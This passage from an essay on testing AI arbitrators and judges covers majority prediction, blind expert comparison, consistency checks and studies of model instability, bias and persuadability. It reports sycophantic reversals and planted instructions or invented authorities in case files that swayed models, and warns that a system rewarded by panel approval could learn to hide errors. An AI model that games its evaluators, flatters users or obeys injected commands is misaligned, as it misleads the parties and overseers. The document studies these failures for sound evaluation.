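Another of Hasday's proposals doesn't require anyone to score outcomes. He suggests that people might accept a machine as more accurate because of how it reaches its decisions. It would predict how each qualified human judge would rule on a case, then rule as most of them would. He justifies this method with the Condorcet Jury Theorem.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that an odd number of judges, n, vote on it. Each judge has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

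P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every whole number k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If p is above one half but below 1, the majority of three or more judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, and P approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. If p is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time with three judges, 73% with nine and 85% with 25.

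If p is below one half, the effect reverses. Nine judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time, and adding more judges makes the result worse. Hasday thinks judges are right more than half the time because governments select them for their expertise, and argues that otherwise a coin could replace them. That is plausible on average, but judges can do worse than a coin on a particular kind of question. In Klerman and Spamann's car accident case, for example, judges who should have applied the newer choice-of-law standard tended to follow the older rule, and an AI that copied the majority would make that error more consistently.

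Hasday lists four conditions for using the theorem:

- The decision must be a choice between two options.
- There must be a defined set of equally qualified judges.
- They must decide independently.
- Each must be equally likely to get the case.

He thinks a federal trial court meets all four when it rules on a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw out a lawsuit because the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if the alleged facts were true. One judge rules alone, and the court could have assigned any of its judges. A commercial service, Pre/Dicta, already predicts how individual federal judges will rule on such motions.

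The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they went to similar law schools and read the same briefs. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time in half of all cases, but only 30% of the time in the other half, which involve a point that most judges misunderstand. Each judge is then right in 60% of cases overall. A majority of nine judges is almost always right in the first half and right about 10% of the time in the second, which averages 55%. In this example, following the majority is less accurate than asking one judge at random.

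Some evidence suggests that judges' votes are correlated. Pawar and colleagues describe a model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicted a US Supreme Court justice's vote with 83% accuracy from the other eight votes and the court's voting history, without considering what the case was about. Some of this correlation must come from competent judges responding to the same case, and the justices also discuss their cases, so the figure doesn't measure shared error, but it does make it risky to assume independence.

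Prediction errors also reduce the benefit, because the theorem is about real votes. If each judge is right 60% of the time and the machine predicts each vote correctly 75% of the time, a predicted vote is right 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). Even if the prediction errors are independent, the predicted majority of nine is then right 62% of the time, only slightly more often than one real judge at 60%.

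The machine also needs a rule for turning probabilities into a decision. In Hasday's example, judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, and judge C is certain to deny it. If the machine counts each judge's more likely vote, the motion succeeds two to one. If it averages the probabilities, the chance of success is four in nine, and the motion fails. Hasday prefers averaging in theory, although he worries that it gives too much influence to predictable judges like C. In this example, averaging also gives the better forecast of a real vote. The motion needs both A's and B's votes because C will deny it, and if A and B decide independently, the chance of that is also four in nine.

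Human judges would have to keep deciding cases without seeing the machine's answer, or their votes would no longer be independent. Hasday compares this problem to the US Sentencing Guidelines, which drew on average past sentences but then influenced later ones.

Arbitration fits the conditions less well than a trial court. The parties often choose the arbitrator, and an award on a $60,000 claim can be any amount up to $60,000. The institution could use the majority view on whether the owner is liable and the median view on how much he owes. In contested cases, its main aim is consistency, so it would not need the theorem to justify doing so.

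### A society of robot appellate judges

Hasday thinks the majority approach works less well for appeal courts, where judges decide together and must also choose how far a new precedent should go. He thinks these panels decide most accurately when they are small, ideologically mixed, and under some pressure to agree without being forced to. Small panels keep judges from leaving the work to others. When a panel is mixed, its judges are less likely to share the same errors, and a potential dissenter can expose colleagues who ignore precedent.

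The pressure to agree is meant to bring the result closer to the average view. If three judges score 8, 7 and 3 on a scale from liberal to conservative, a majority vote tends to produce the middle judge's position, 7. If the majority has to bargain with the third judge, the result may be closer to the average, 6. Studies of the federal appeal courts partly support this. Panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee decide less conservatively than panels with three Republican appointees, and the same pattern holds for Democratic majorities. Judges dissented in 2.6% of cases in those courts between 1990 and 2007, compared with 62% at the Supreme Court.

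Hasday imagines nine robot justices, each modelled on a current member of the Supreme Court. They would hear cases in mixed panels of three and negotiate the outcome. Each would earn points for an opinion close to its own view, for how much the case mattered to it, and for a unanimous decision. The human justices would still hear some cases, partly to keep the models up to date. He calls this science fiction for now, and says no process yet has the general acceptance that his argument needs.

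The plan also depends on Hasday's view of accuracy, which treats the position that the largest number of judges can accept as the most correct one. That is a reasonable aim when the law leaves the question open, but if the statute clearly requires the position at 8, a compromise at 6 is wrong. The reward for unanimity could make this worse, since robot justices could earn it by giving way without being persuaded. If designers built all nine from the same language model, they might also share its mistakes even if their politics seemed different, which would defeat the purpose of mixing the panel. Before relying on such a panel, a court could test it on settled cases to see whether it got more of them right than a single copy of the model did.

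## Having experts compare decisions and reasons blind

A system scored on how often it matches past awards gets no credit when its award is better than the human's. An institution can avoid this problem with a *blind comparison*, in which experts read a human's award and an AI's award on the same case file and choose between them without knowing which is which. The institution has to tell the experts what "better" means, even though they may disagree about the law.

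### Volokh's persuasion test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposed that the better decision is the one that persuades the experts. The essay predates the current generation of language models and reports no test of any system. It is a thought experiment about what should follow if software could one day argue as well as lawyers do.

Volokh would evaluate an AI judge by its output and ignore how the AI produced it, just as a patient can rely on an accurate diagnosis without knowing how the doctor thinks. The output would have to include a written opinion, because he expects nobody would trust a decision without one.

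Volokh would also compare the software with ordinary people instead of with perfection. His *Modified John Henry Test* is named after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died from the effort. Volokh considers the victory practically pointless, because the railway could not hire a team of John Henrys and the drill only had to beat the average worker. In his test, a program and perhaps ten average practitioners do the same ten tasks, and ten experts rate the results blind. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average practitioner. The practitioners should be the kind of people the software would replace, so software for $60,000 construction claims would compete with the arbitrators who usually hear them.

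Volokh chose persuasion as the criterion because people disagree about which decisions are fair, wise or correct, and one person may find several results defensible. Each expert can still say whether an opinion led her to agree with its result. A lawyer can praise an argument that leaves her unconvinced, so an institution following Volokh should ask its experts which award they would sign, not which is better argued.

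The same criterion suggests a way to build an AI judge. The software writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, scores each opinion for persuasiveness, and chooses the result whose opinion scores highest. In the change-order dispute, it would write one award for the owner, another for the contractor and perhaps a third that splits the money, then issue the one it predicts arbitrators will find most convincing. If the most convincing award favors the side with the weaker legal position, this method will still choose it.

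### Limits on the test

Volokh would test fact-finding by accuracy rather than persuasion, because a factual question can have a known answer. He would give the contestants documents and recordings of witnesses, some of whom are lying or mistaken. The organisers would know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence surfaced later or because they had withheld it from the contestants. An arbitration institution could look for old disputes in which a recording of the site conversation turned up after the award, remove the recording from the file, and see whether human and AI arbitrators can work out if the manager said "go ahead".

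Volokh admits that these cases are not typical, since many disputes never produce a sure answer. But he asks why we should trust an AI less than humans on unclear cases if it does as well as they do on the clear ones. One reason to trust it less is that it could get the same score as humans in a different way. A system that had learned to favor detailed accounts might do well until parties learned to supply more detail. Volokh worries about litigants exploiting such glitches, and notes that a single program may decide far more cases than any one judge.

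Volokh also sees limited use for the test when judges develop new law, because they often have to predict what a rule will do. An AI could win by making predictions that merely sound plausible to experts who are bad at prediction themselves. He still thinks persuasion is the best measure available for such cases. Arbitrators seldom make law for anyone but the parties, but the same problem arises with any part of an award that the experts can't check.

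The result also depends on who the experts are. People with different legal philosophies find different opinions persuasive, so Volokh expects different panels to choose different AI judges. For arbitration, he suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree on test cases and acceptable results, and then both endorse an AI arbitrator that does well on them. This would be a useful safeguard where a company has imposed the arbitration clause, though he concedes that the two groups might not agree on the results.

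### A protocol for construction awards

Suppose an institution wants to run a blind comparison on 200 construction claims that arbitrators can decide on documents alone.

The institution could recruit retired arbitrators for the panel and pay them a flat fee, as Volokh suggests for retired judges. Half might have spent their careers representing owners and half representing contractors. The institution should choose the panelists itself rather than let the vendor do so, and should exclude anyone who wrote an award in the test.

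New claims are the best cases to use for this comparison. The arbitrator decides each one as usual, the AI drafts an award from the same submissions, and neither has access to the other's work. The institution issues only the arbitrator's award. Both awards are based on the same information, and nobody has to pay arbitrators to write 200 extra awards for the comparison.

Removing the names may not be enough to hide who wrote each award. A panellist might recognise the AI's award by its length, headings or favourite phrases, and vote according to what she thinks of AI. The institution can require a common template and word limit, have one copy-editor edit both awards, and randomise which one the panellist reads first. After she votes, she should guess which award the AI wrote. If panellists guess correctly in 115 or more of 200 pairs, the blinding has probably failed, because people guessing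 at random would do that well only about 2% of the time.

Before seeing either award, each panellist should read the file and record which results she could accept and which she would choose, so that the awards don't influence her. She then marks whether each award's result is acceptable and, separately, whether its reasons are sound. Finally, she says which award she would sign, with "either" as an option.

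The institution should also count the awards that no competent arbitrator could sign, because a narrow loss and a disastrous one count the same in a vote. An AI might win 110 pairs by a small margin and invent testimony in ten of the others. Volokh makes a similar point about court interpreters: turning "I didn't do it" into "I did it" is much worse than a minor slip.

### What 110 votes out of 200 show

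Suppose one panellist votes on each pair, nobody answers "either", and the panel prefers the AI's award in 110 of the 200 pairs, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95% of such tests, is

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.55 ± 0.07,

or about 48% to 62%. This range includes 50%, so the test has not shown that experts prefer the AI's awards. It would take about 115 votes to show that.

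Volokh asks only that the AI do at least as well as the average human, but 110 votes don't quite establish this either, since the true share could be 48%. Whether that is close enough depends on how much worse than a human the institution would let the system be, which the institution should decide before anyone counts the votes.

If experts really prefer the AI's award 55% of the time, the institution needs about 780 pairs of awards to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The ten tasks in Volokh's illustration would be far too few, because software exactly as good as the human would still win seven or more of ten comparisons 17% of the time.

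These calculations assume that the votes are independent. If ten panellists vote on the same 20 pairs, the institution also gets 200 votes, but a badly written award will lose many of them at once. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 votes carry as much information as 54 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the interval widens to about 42% to 68%. Adding files is therefore usually more informative than adding panellists.

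Some files still need several votes, because an average may not show how the panel divided. Suppose five panellists vote on every pair and 60% of all votes favour the AI. If they split 3 to 2 for the AI every time, that suggests the two awards were hard to tell apart in quality. If they voted unanimously for the AI in 60% of pairs and for the human in the other 40%, the AI is clearly worse on two files in five, and someone should find out what those files have in common. The institution should publish the split for each file as well as the total.

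It should also separate the pairs in which both awards reach the same result from those in which they disagree. The 110 votes might break down like this:

| Pairs | Number | Votes for the AI's award | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same result | 140 | 65 | 46% | 38% to 55% |
| Opposite results | 60 | 45 | 75% | 64% to 86% |
| All | 200 | 110 | 55% | 48% to 62% |

When both decisions in a pair reach the same result, panellists can choose only on the reasons, and they show no clear preference. The AI's overall lead comes entirely from the pairs with opposite results. If those cases have settled answers, the AI is getting more of them right, which is a real advantage. If they are contested, the panel may just share the AI's tendency, perhaps to favour written terms, and a different panel might have reversed the vote.

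### Why reasons count

Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on the Model Law published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). Article 31(2) of the Model Law requires an award to state "the reasons upon which it is based", unless the parties have agreed to do without them or the award only records a settlement. An AI that always named the right winner but gave no reasons would not meet this requirement.

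Having to give reasons can also change the result. An arbitrator who leans towards the contractor may find, when writing the award, that she can't reconcile that result with the change-order clause. The reasons also let the losing party check whether she dealt with his main argument. They matter even more when an AI drafts the award, because the reviewing arbitrator needs something to check. Volokh expects AI judges to explain themselves more often than human judges, who frequently rule on a motion in a single line. People may trust a human judge because of her character or her oath, but they can assess an AI judge only by its written justification.

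An award with the right result but bad reasons should therefore fail. The institution should record this separately from a wrong result, because bad reasons may need only redrafting, whereas a wrong result would make the wrong party pay.

### Persuasive awards that are wrong

A well-written award can persuade experts and still be wrong. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates and are good at spotting improper appeals to emotion. He suggests that if they accept an opinion's reasoning, no one could want more from its author.

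This reply is fair where the fault is a weak legal argument, which an experienced judge can spot by reading the decision. It is less convincing where the fault is a false statement about a 900-page file. GPT-4.1's judgment in the Polish exam impressed the committee until its members read it more closely, even though they were marking with the official answers. A panellist with many awards to read may never reread one closely.

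The institution can measure the danger by planting errors in some of the human and AI awards, as it would to test an AI marker. If panellists miss half of them, their approval is weak evidence that an award is accurate. Clerks could also check every citation before the panel votes. Such checks become more important if developers use the panel's approval as a reward in training, since the system could learn to write errors that panellists don't notice. (Whether an AI judge is itself too easily persuaded by the parties needs a separate test.)

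### Reasons that did not produce the result

Volokh, like Posner, accepts that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. He asks an AI judge only for reasons that support its decision, not for an explanation of *why* it decided as it did. He thinks human judges are much the same, because they often can't tell why they believed one witness over another and work out an explanation afterwards.

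That position is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 31(2), which requires the reasons on which the award is based. The arbitrator who signs the award can supply them if she has examined the draft's reasons and decided for the same ones. If nobody does this, a tester can still learn something about the real basis for the decision by changing the file. Suppose the draft's stated reason for the contractor winning is that the manager approved the work. The tester deletes the approval and runs the system again. If the contractor still wins, on a new ground that the original file also supported, the approval probably didn't decide the case.

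In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a more radical objection, which would apply even if an AI's decisions matched a good judge's word for word. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts exactly what a human judge would have written by finding patterns in existing texts. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain characters tend to follow certain others in legal documents. This explains how the monster arrived at the order but doesn't attempt to show why Tom *ought* to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave. The monster's written opinion would contain legal reasons, but they would not be the basis of its decision.

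He argues that every AI system built on statistical patterns in data has this defect, however accurate it becomes. The defect wouldn't matter in an economist's forecast, which nobody expects to be justified, but a court order has to be justified to the person it binds. He thinks adding reasons afterwards is not enough, because many cases have no single right outcome in advance, and the outcome is right partly because it came from a process that decides on the basis of reasons. This resembles Rawls's condition that a fair procedure justifies a result only if someone actually carries it out. The objection is therefore most serious for contested cases, where institutions also most need blind comparison because they have no answer key.

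Ebrahimi Afrouzi also answers Volokh's point that human judges don't know their own reasons. If that were true, he says, it would discredit human judging without making AI judging any better. He thinks people do reason consciously from rules, whatever is happening in their neurons. His standard is low enough that even a judge who applies rules mechanically can meet it, because a rule is at least the right kind of reason for ordering someone to pay. The counterexample that worries him most is the jury, which gives no reasons.

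The low standard makes Ebrahimi Afrouzi's conclusion about AI harder to defend. If a system's awards change correctly whenever a tester rewrites the change-order clause, and stay the same when the tester changes irrelevant details, it is hard to maintain that the clause plays no part in the basis of the decision. He would say that the system is still only predicting what people will regard as correct. But he denies that describing a judge's neurons can settle whether she is reasoning, so he needs to explain why a statistical description can settle it for software. He argues that algorithms reduce to the activity of their circuits, while minds do not reduce to the activity of brains. Experts comparing awards cannot confirm or refute that claim, so an institution that accepts it should not let AI issue awards, however the experts vote.

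Such an institution might still use AI drafts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a human who reconsiders the case from scratch might supply the missing rationale, but says this would make the AI's decision redundant. That goes too far, because an arbitrator who studies the file and adopts the draft's reasons as her own may still save hours of writing. His other worry, that overworked reviewers will approve whatever they receive, is more serious.

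An institution can investigate that worry by giving the panel both awards that an arbitrator has reviewed and the AI's unreviewed drafts. Volokh suggests a similar comparison for legal briefs, and says that if experts find no measurable difference, human editing may not be worth its cost. But experts could also find no difference because the editors barely looked at the drafts. Planting errors in the drafts before the arbitrators review them would help show whether that is the reason.

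### The work before the award

Judging also involves more than writing a decision. Before an arbitrator writes anything, she may order a missing document, notice that the site manager avoided a question, and ask it again. A panel that compares finished awards can't assess any of this. Volokh's fact-finding test leaves it out too, because the contestants watch recordings and can't question the witnesses.

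The omission matters least for claims that the parties have agreed to submit on documents, though even there a good arbitrator might ask for the letter that defined the manager's authority. To test how well arbitrators gather evidence, an institution could give human and AI arbitrators an incomplete file and let them request documents and question people playing the contractor and the manager from a script. The panel would then rate the questions as well as the award. An AI that has passed only the comparison of finished awards has not shown that it can decide the oral-approval claim if the contractor and the manager remember the conversation differently and need to be questioned.

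## Testing consistency and openness to argument without an answer key

An arbitration institution has no answer key for the oral-approval claim, but it can still detect that a system handles it badly. If the system orders the owner to pay on Monday and rejects the same claim on Tuesday, on the same file and law, it does not meet the aim of deciding identical claims alike, regardless of who should have won.

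Four tests work this way. Each compares the system's decision on the original file with its decision on a copy.

| Test | What the tester changes in the copy | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Nothing | Same winner |
| Order swap | The owner's submission comes first instead of second | Same winner |
| Irrelevant fact | The contractor has a different name | Same winner |
| Decisive fact | The file now contains a signed change order for the work and the price | The contractor wins |

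The last test works because the new document turns a contested case into a settled one. Testers can also add facts that help one side without settling the claim. For instance, adding an email in which the owner thanks the contractor for the extra work shouldn't turn a win for the contractor into a loss.

### Asking the same question again

Language models pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and many users expect a model at temperature zero to give the same answer every time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this on 500 US appeals in which the judges had disagreed. They had a language model summarise each case and change the names, because the models under test had probably seen the original opinions. Each model then answered every question 20 times at temperature zero.

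Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Outsiders can't be sure why, because the companies keep the details of their systems private. One possible cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so servers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. That difference may be enough to change a close choice between two words.

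These percentages overstate *self-disagreement*, the share of cases in which the outcome changes when someone asks again. A question counted as unstable if even one answer out of 20 differed. If a model finds for the owner in 19 runs out of 20, two new runs will differ about 10% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If it splits 14 to 6, they will differ 42% of the time. Even on an evenly divided question, two runs differ about half the time, so GPT-4o's self-disagreement was at most about half of 43%.

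A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. An arbitrator who reviews one well-reasoned draft for the owner therefore can't tell that another run would have produced an equally good draft for the contractor. The institution could run the system 21 times on each file and show her how the results split, along with the draft. Using the majority result would also make the outcome more consistent. If the system finds for the owner in 70% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will do so about 97% of the time. If the system is equally likely to find for either side, the majority result is still random, and she should probably decide the claim without the draft.

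A vendor could pass the repeat test by saving the first answer to each file and returning it again. Two contractors with identical claims could still get different decisions because their lawyers worded the claims differently, so some of the repeats should use reworded files.

### How much freedom the instructions allow

Newer models also change their answers, and how often depends on their instructions. Epstein (2026) studied this in *Thumb on the scale* using a wargame, an exercise in which players act out a crisis and an adjudicator decides whether each action succeeds. Wargames have no answer key either, and the people who run them have long argued about how much discretion the adjudicator should have.

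In Epstein's exercise, a player proposes an action and states its chance of success. The adjudicator turns this into a target number, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus any bonus, reaches the target. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the original die rolls, and compared four methods of adjudication:

- *Rigid*: a rulebook converts the player's stated odds into a target, and the number of arguments for and against determines the bonus.
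- *Semi-Rigid*: a language model starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them within limits, with a stated reason.
- *Free*: a language model sets the numbers from its own view of the action.
- *Estimative*: four language models each give a view separately, and the median counts.

In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Under the Free method, Gemini 3.1 Pro set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

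Because the rolls stayed fixed, rerunning the same model could change an outcome only if the model set different numbers. Epstein calls the share of outcomes that changed the *noise floor*, which is the same as self-disagreement.

| Model | Outcomes changed on a repeat run, Semi-Rigid | Outcomes changed on a repeat run, Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

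A model that starts from a given number should vary less than one that doesn't, but copying the number doesn't fully explain this result. Opus 5 kept the rulebook's target in only 16% of its Semi-Rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its rulings still disagreed with each other less often.

An institution could try a Semi-Rigid method on change-order claims. It could tell the system that a claim without a signed change order fails unless one of several listed exceptions applies, and require a reason for any departure from that rule. Awards would probably be more consistent than if the system were just asked who should win. But this default favours owners, so the institution would first have to check that the contract and the law set the same default.

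Comparisons also need to account for the noise floor. Under the Free method, replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 17.5% of outcomes, but two judges with these noise floors and no other difference would still disagree on 14.7%. Nine games are too few to confirm an effect as small as the remaining 2.8 points. Tests that swap order or add irrelevant facts need the same correction. If a system changes 10% of its outcomes when the file stays the same, a change of 12% after a swap is weak evidence that order matters.

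Overall success rates don't show most of these changes. The four-model panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An arbitration system could likewise find for contractors in 60% of cases before and after an update, even if many individual results had changed.

The models on the panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and wide disagreement among them did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's. An institution therefore shouldn't rely on a system's stated confidence to decide which drafts need a closer look.

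Epstein's study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one scenario. The repeat runs came six weeks after the originals, so model updates may have caused some of the changes.

### Altering one fact

A program that always finds for the owner passes every test that changes only irrelevant facts, so testers need to change decisive facts as well. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures how systems respond to both kinds of change, using Chinese criminal cases. It defines *invariance* as the share of irrelevant changes after which a system gives the same answer, and *change alignment* as the share of legally important changes after which it gives a different one. A system that flipped a coin to decide between two parties would score about 50% on each.

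Change alignment gives credit for any change, even from one wrong answer to another. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked whether the new answer named the correct statutes. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for change alignment and 0.69 for correct statutes. In the change-order dispute, the equivalent check is whether the contractor wins once the signed document is in the file.

GPT-5.2 did much worse when the researchers added misleading material, such as invented legal authorities or instructions to reach a particular verdict. Its answer stayed the same in only about 6% of these tests. Each answer was a list of statutes, so adding one wrong statute counted as a change, and the figure would probably be higher for a simple choice between two parties. When a logic program checked the model's facts against formal versions of the statutes, the share of unchanged answers rose to 26%. The parties to an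 arbitration write much of what the system reads, so an institution should test for planted instructions as well as for innocent details.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested the effect of irrelevant facts on a larger scale. They altered details in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They gave the resulting 177,100 versions to 16 models. At temperature zero, altering a detail changed the output in over 15% of judgments on average. Some of these changes must have occurred because models can give different answers even when the input is identical.

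Hu and colleagues separated bias from noise by checking whether sentences shifted consistently in one direction, since noise would lengthen some and shorten others. They found significant bias in 14 of the 15 models tested at this setting. When a defendant's sex affected the sentence, for instance, the models were generally more lenient towards women, as earlier research had found human decision-makers to be.

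Models with more random outputs showed fewer significant biases, probably because the noise hid them, so an institution could mistake an erratic system for a fair one. Models whose sentences came closer to the real ones showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned the bias from past judgments. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

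The same method works on change-order files. Suppose describing the contractor as a foreign firm instead of a local one changes the outcome in 20 of 200 files. If ten go each way, noise is enough to explain the changes. If 18 go against the foreign firm, it isn't, because noise would produce such an uneven split only about once in 2,500 tests.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Irrelevant emotional stories had almost no effect on eight models applying fixed institutional rules. In immigration cases the average shift was 0.8 percentage points. A sentencing judge chooses from a range of sentences, so an irrelevant detail can influence the result more than it could where a rule dictates the outcome. The oral-approval claim is more like sentencing in this respect. Seven of the eight models also followed a one-line instruction that reversed the decision rule,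 so a model that ignores an emotional story may still follow a planted command.

### Changing the advocate

An adjudicator should respond to some changes in argument, and its result may properly change if the contractor's lawyer points out an exception to the clause that it had missed. But if the result changes only because someone wrote the same case more fluently, the party with the better lawyer has an advantage unrelated to the contract. Suttle and Lillis set out to measure *persuadability*, how far a judge's outcomes depend on which advocate argues a side when the case is held fixed.

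The cases were the 15 split decisions from US, English and Irish courts. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each side of each case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone, and five more after also reading a summary of the arguments in the real case. This produced 1,200 arguments.

The judges were 20 configurations of large and small language models, many differing only in how much the model reasoned. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, then named a winner. The two arguments came from different advocates and appeared in random order. The researchers discarded 35 of the 24,000 trials because the judge did not clearly name a party.

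Advocates appeared at random on either side of each case, so if a judge took no notice of the arguments, each advocate should win about half the time. For two advocates who meet in n trials and win m1 and m2 of them, *pairwise persuadability* is

|m1 − m2| / 2n.

A pair's score is how far the more successful advocate's win rate exceeds 50%, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. *Population persuadability* is the average score across all six pairs of advocates, weighted by how often each pair met.

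Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, which correspond to win rates of 63% to 91%. The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the lower part of that range, between 0.16 and 0.29, but with them as judges the stronger advocate still won 66% to 79% of these contests, regardless of which side it was assigned.

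Some of this effect came from legal substance. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one copy the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. But some judges also responded to the number of arguments. With each of the four Qwen configurations as judge, the side that made more arguments won 55% to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. The number of arguments may partly reflect how strong a case was, but lawyers who learned of such a pattern would have a reason to pad or trim their submissions.

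### Why a coin-flipping judge looks independent

A judge that tossed a coin in every trial would also let each advocate win half the time, so its true persuadability would be zero. Its measured score would be slightly higher, about 0.04 with 100 trials per pair, because the formula treats any chance difference in wins as positive. A low score can therefore come from a judge that forms its own view of the law or from one that can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

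To distinguish between these, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which also had the lowest population persuadability, had the highest rate, roughly what random verdicts would produce. Of the 20 judges, three significantly favoured the first party and five the second.

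The researchers conclude that order has a substantial effect beyond ordinary inconsistency. The evidence is good for some judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. With its larger reasoning allowance, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it saw no arguments. Two runs would therefore differ at most 6% of the time, but 18% of its results changed after the swap. The evidence is weak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With its larger allowance, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could differ up to 15% of the time, and only 11% of its results changed after the swap. Repeating each trial in the original order would have given a fairer comparison.

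In another experiment, the judges first decided each case without any arguments. They then saw a GPT-5.1 argument for the party they had ruled against, with no reply from the other side. With their larger reasoning allowances, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, changed its decision in 82%. Because GPT-5-nano accepted most arguments when it saw them alone, its low score with two advocates probably came from an inability to choose between them, while the large models' low scores look more like independent judgment.

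Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55% of trials when the prompt included its earlier decision and presented the opposing argument as the user's reply, compared with 11% otherwise. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user. If a party asks an institution to reconsider a draft award, starting a fresh run with both sides' submissions would be safer than continuing the old conversation.

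### How persuadable an adjudicator should be

A hearing is pointless if the adjudicator's decisions never respond to argument, but at a score of 0.5 the choice of advocate decides every case. Suttle and Lillis treat the acceptable score between these extremes as a political question with no correct answer. They think it depends partly on how the justice system should treat people who are less able to argue their case.

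An institution can be stricter about settled cases, where an advocate's skill should hardly ever change the result. It could have strong and weak advocates argue the variant with the signed change order, and count every win for the owner as an error. For contested cases, it would be useful to compare the AI's decisions with those of human arbitrators who read the same arguments. Suttle and Lillis leave that experiment to future work.

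Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, not much better than if both had guessed. Both gave GPT-5.1 the highest win rate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges seem to have responded to something the graduates did not value, but the graduates disagreed so often that their ratings are weak evidence that the AI judges were wrong.

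A developer could lower a persuadability score by making the system more random, so an institution should always read the score alongside the repeat-run results.

### Choosing a model as choosing an arbitrator

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Lemon sends some disputes to Kleros, an online service in which randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. Under the same rules as the jurors, ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14. Claude's result was closer to the jurors' results.

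The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases, only three more than the 85 in which a program that always found for the exchange would have agreed. Ten of the 11 changes favoured the exchange, and customers' wins fell from 14 to 5. The article reports no repeat runs, but noise should produce changes in both directions, and would produce a ten-to-one split only about 1% of the time.

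In one of these cases, a customer denied making a card payment of about $60, and the exchange had no evidence that he had authorised it. Opus 4.7 found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that the exchange's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove his claim. Competent lawyers could probably defend either approach. The article recommends panels of several models. Its writers hold posts at Kleros, so they have an interest in that conclusion, though they have published the data.

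Models can also disagree when they all get the arithmetic right. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when damages would fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 always recommended breaking it, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Every model had correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would pay. Rizner works for the legal software company Filevine. Advising a client is different from deciding a dispute, but an arbitrator's view of broken promises could affect her awards too.

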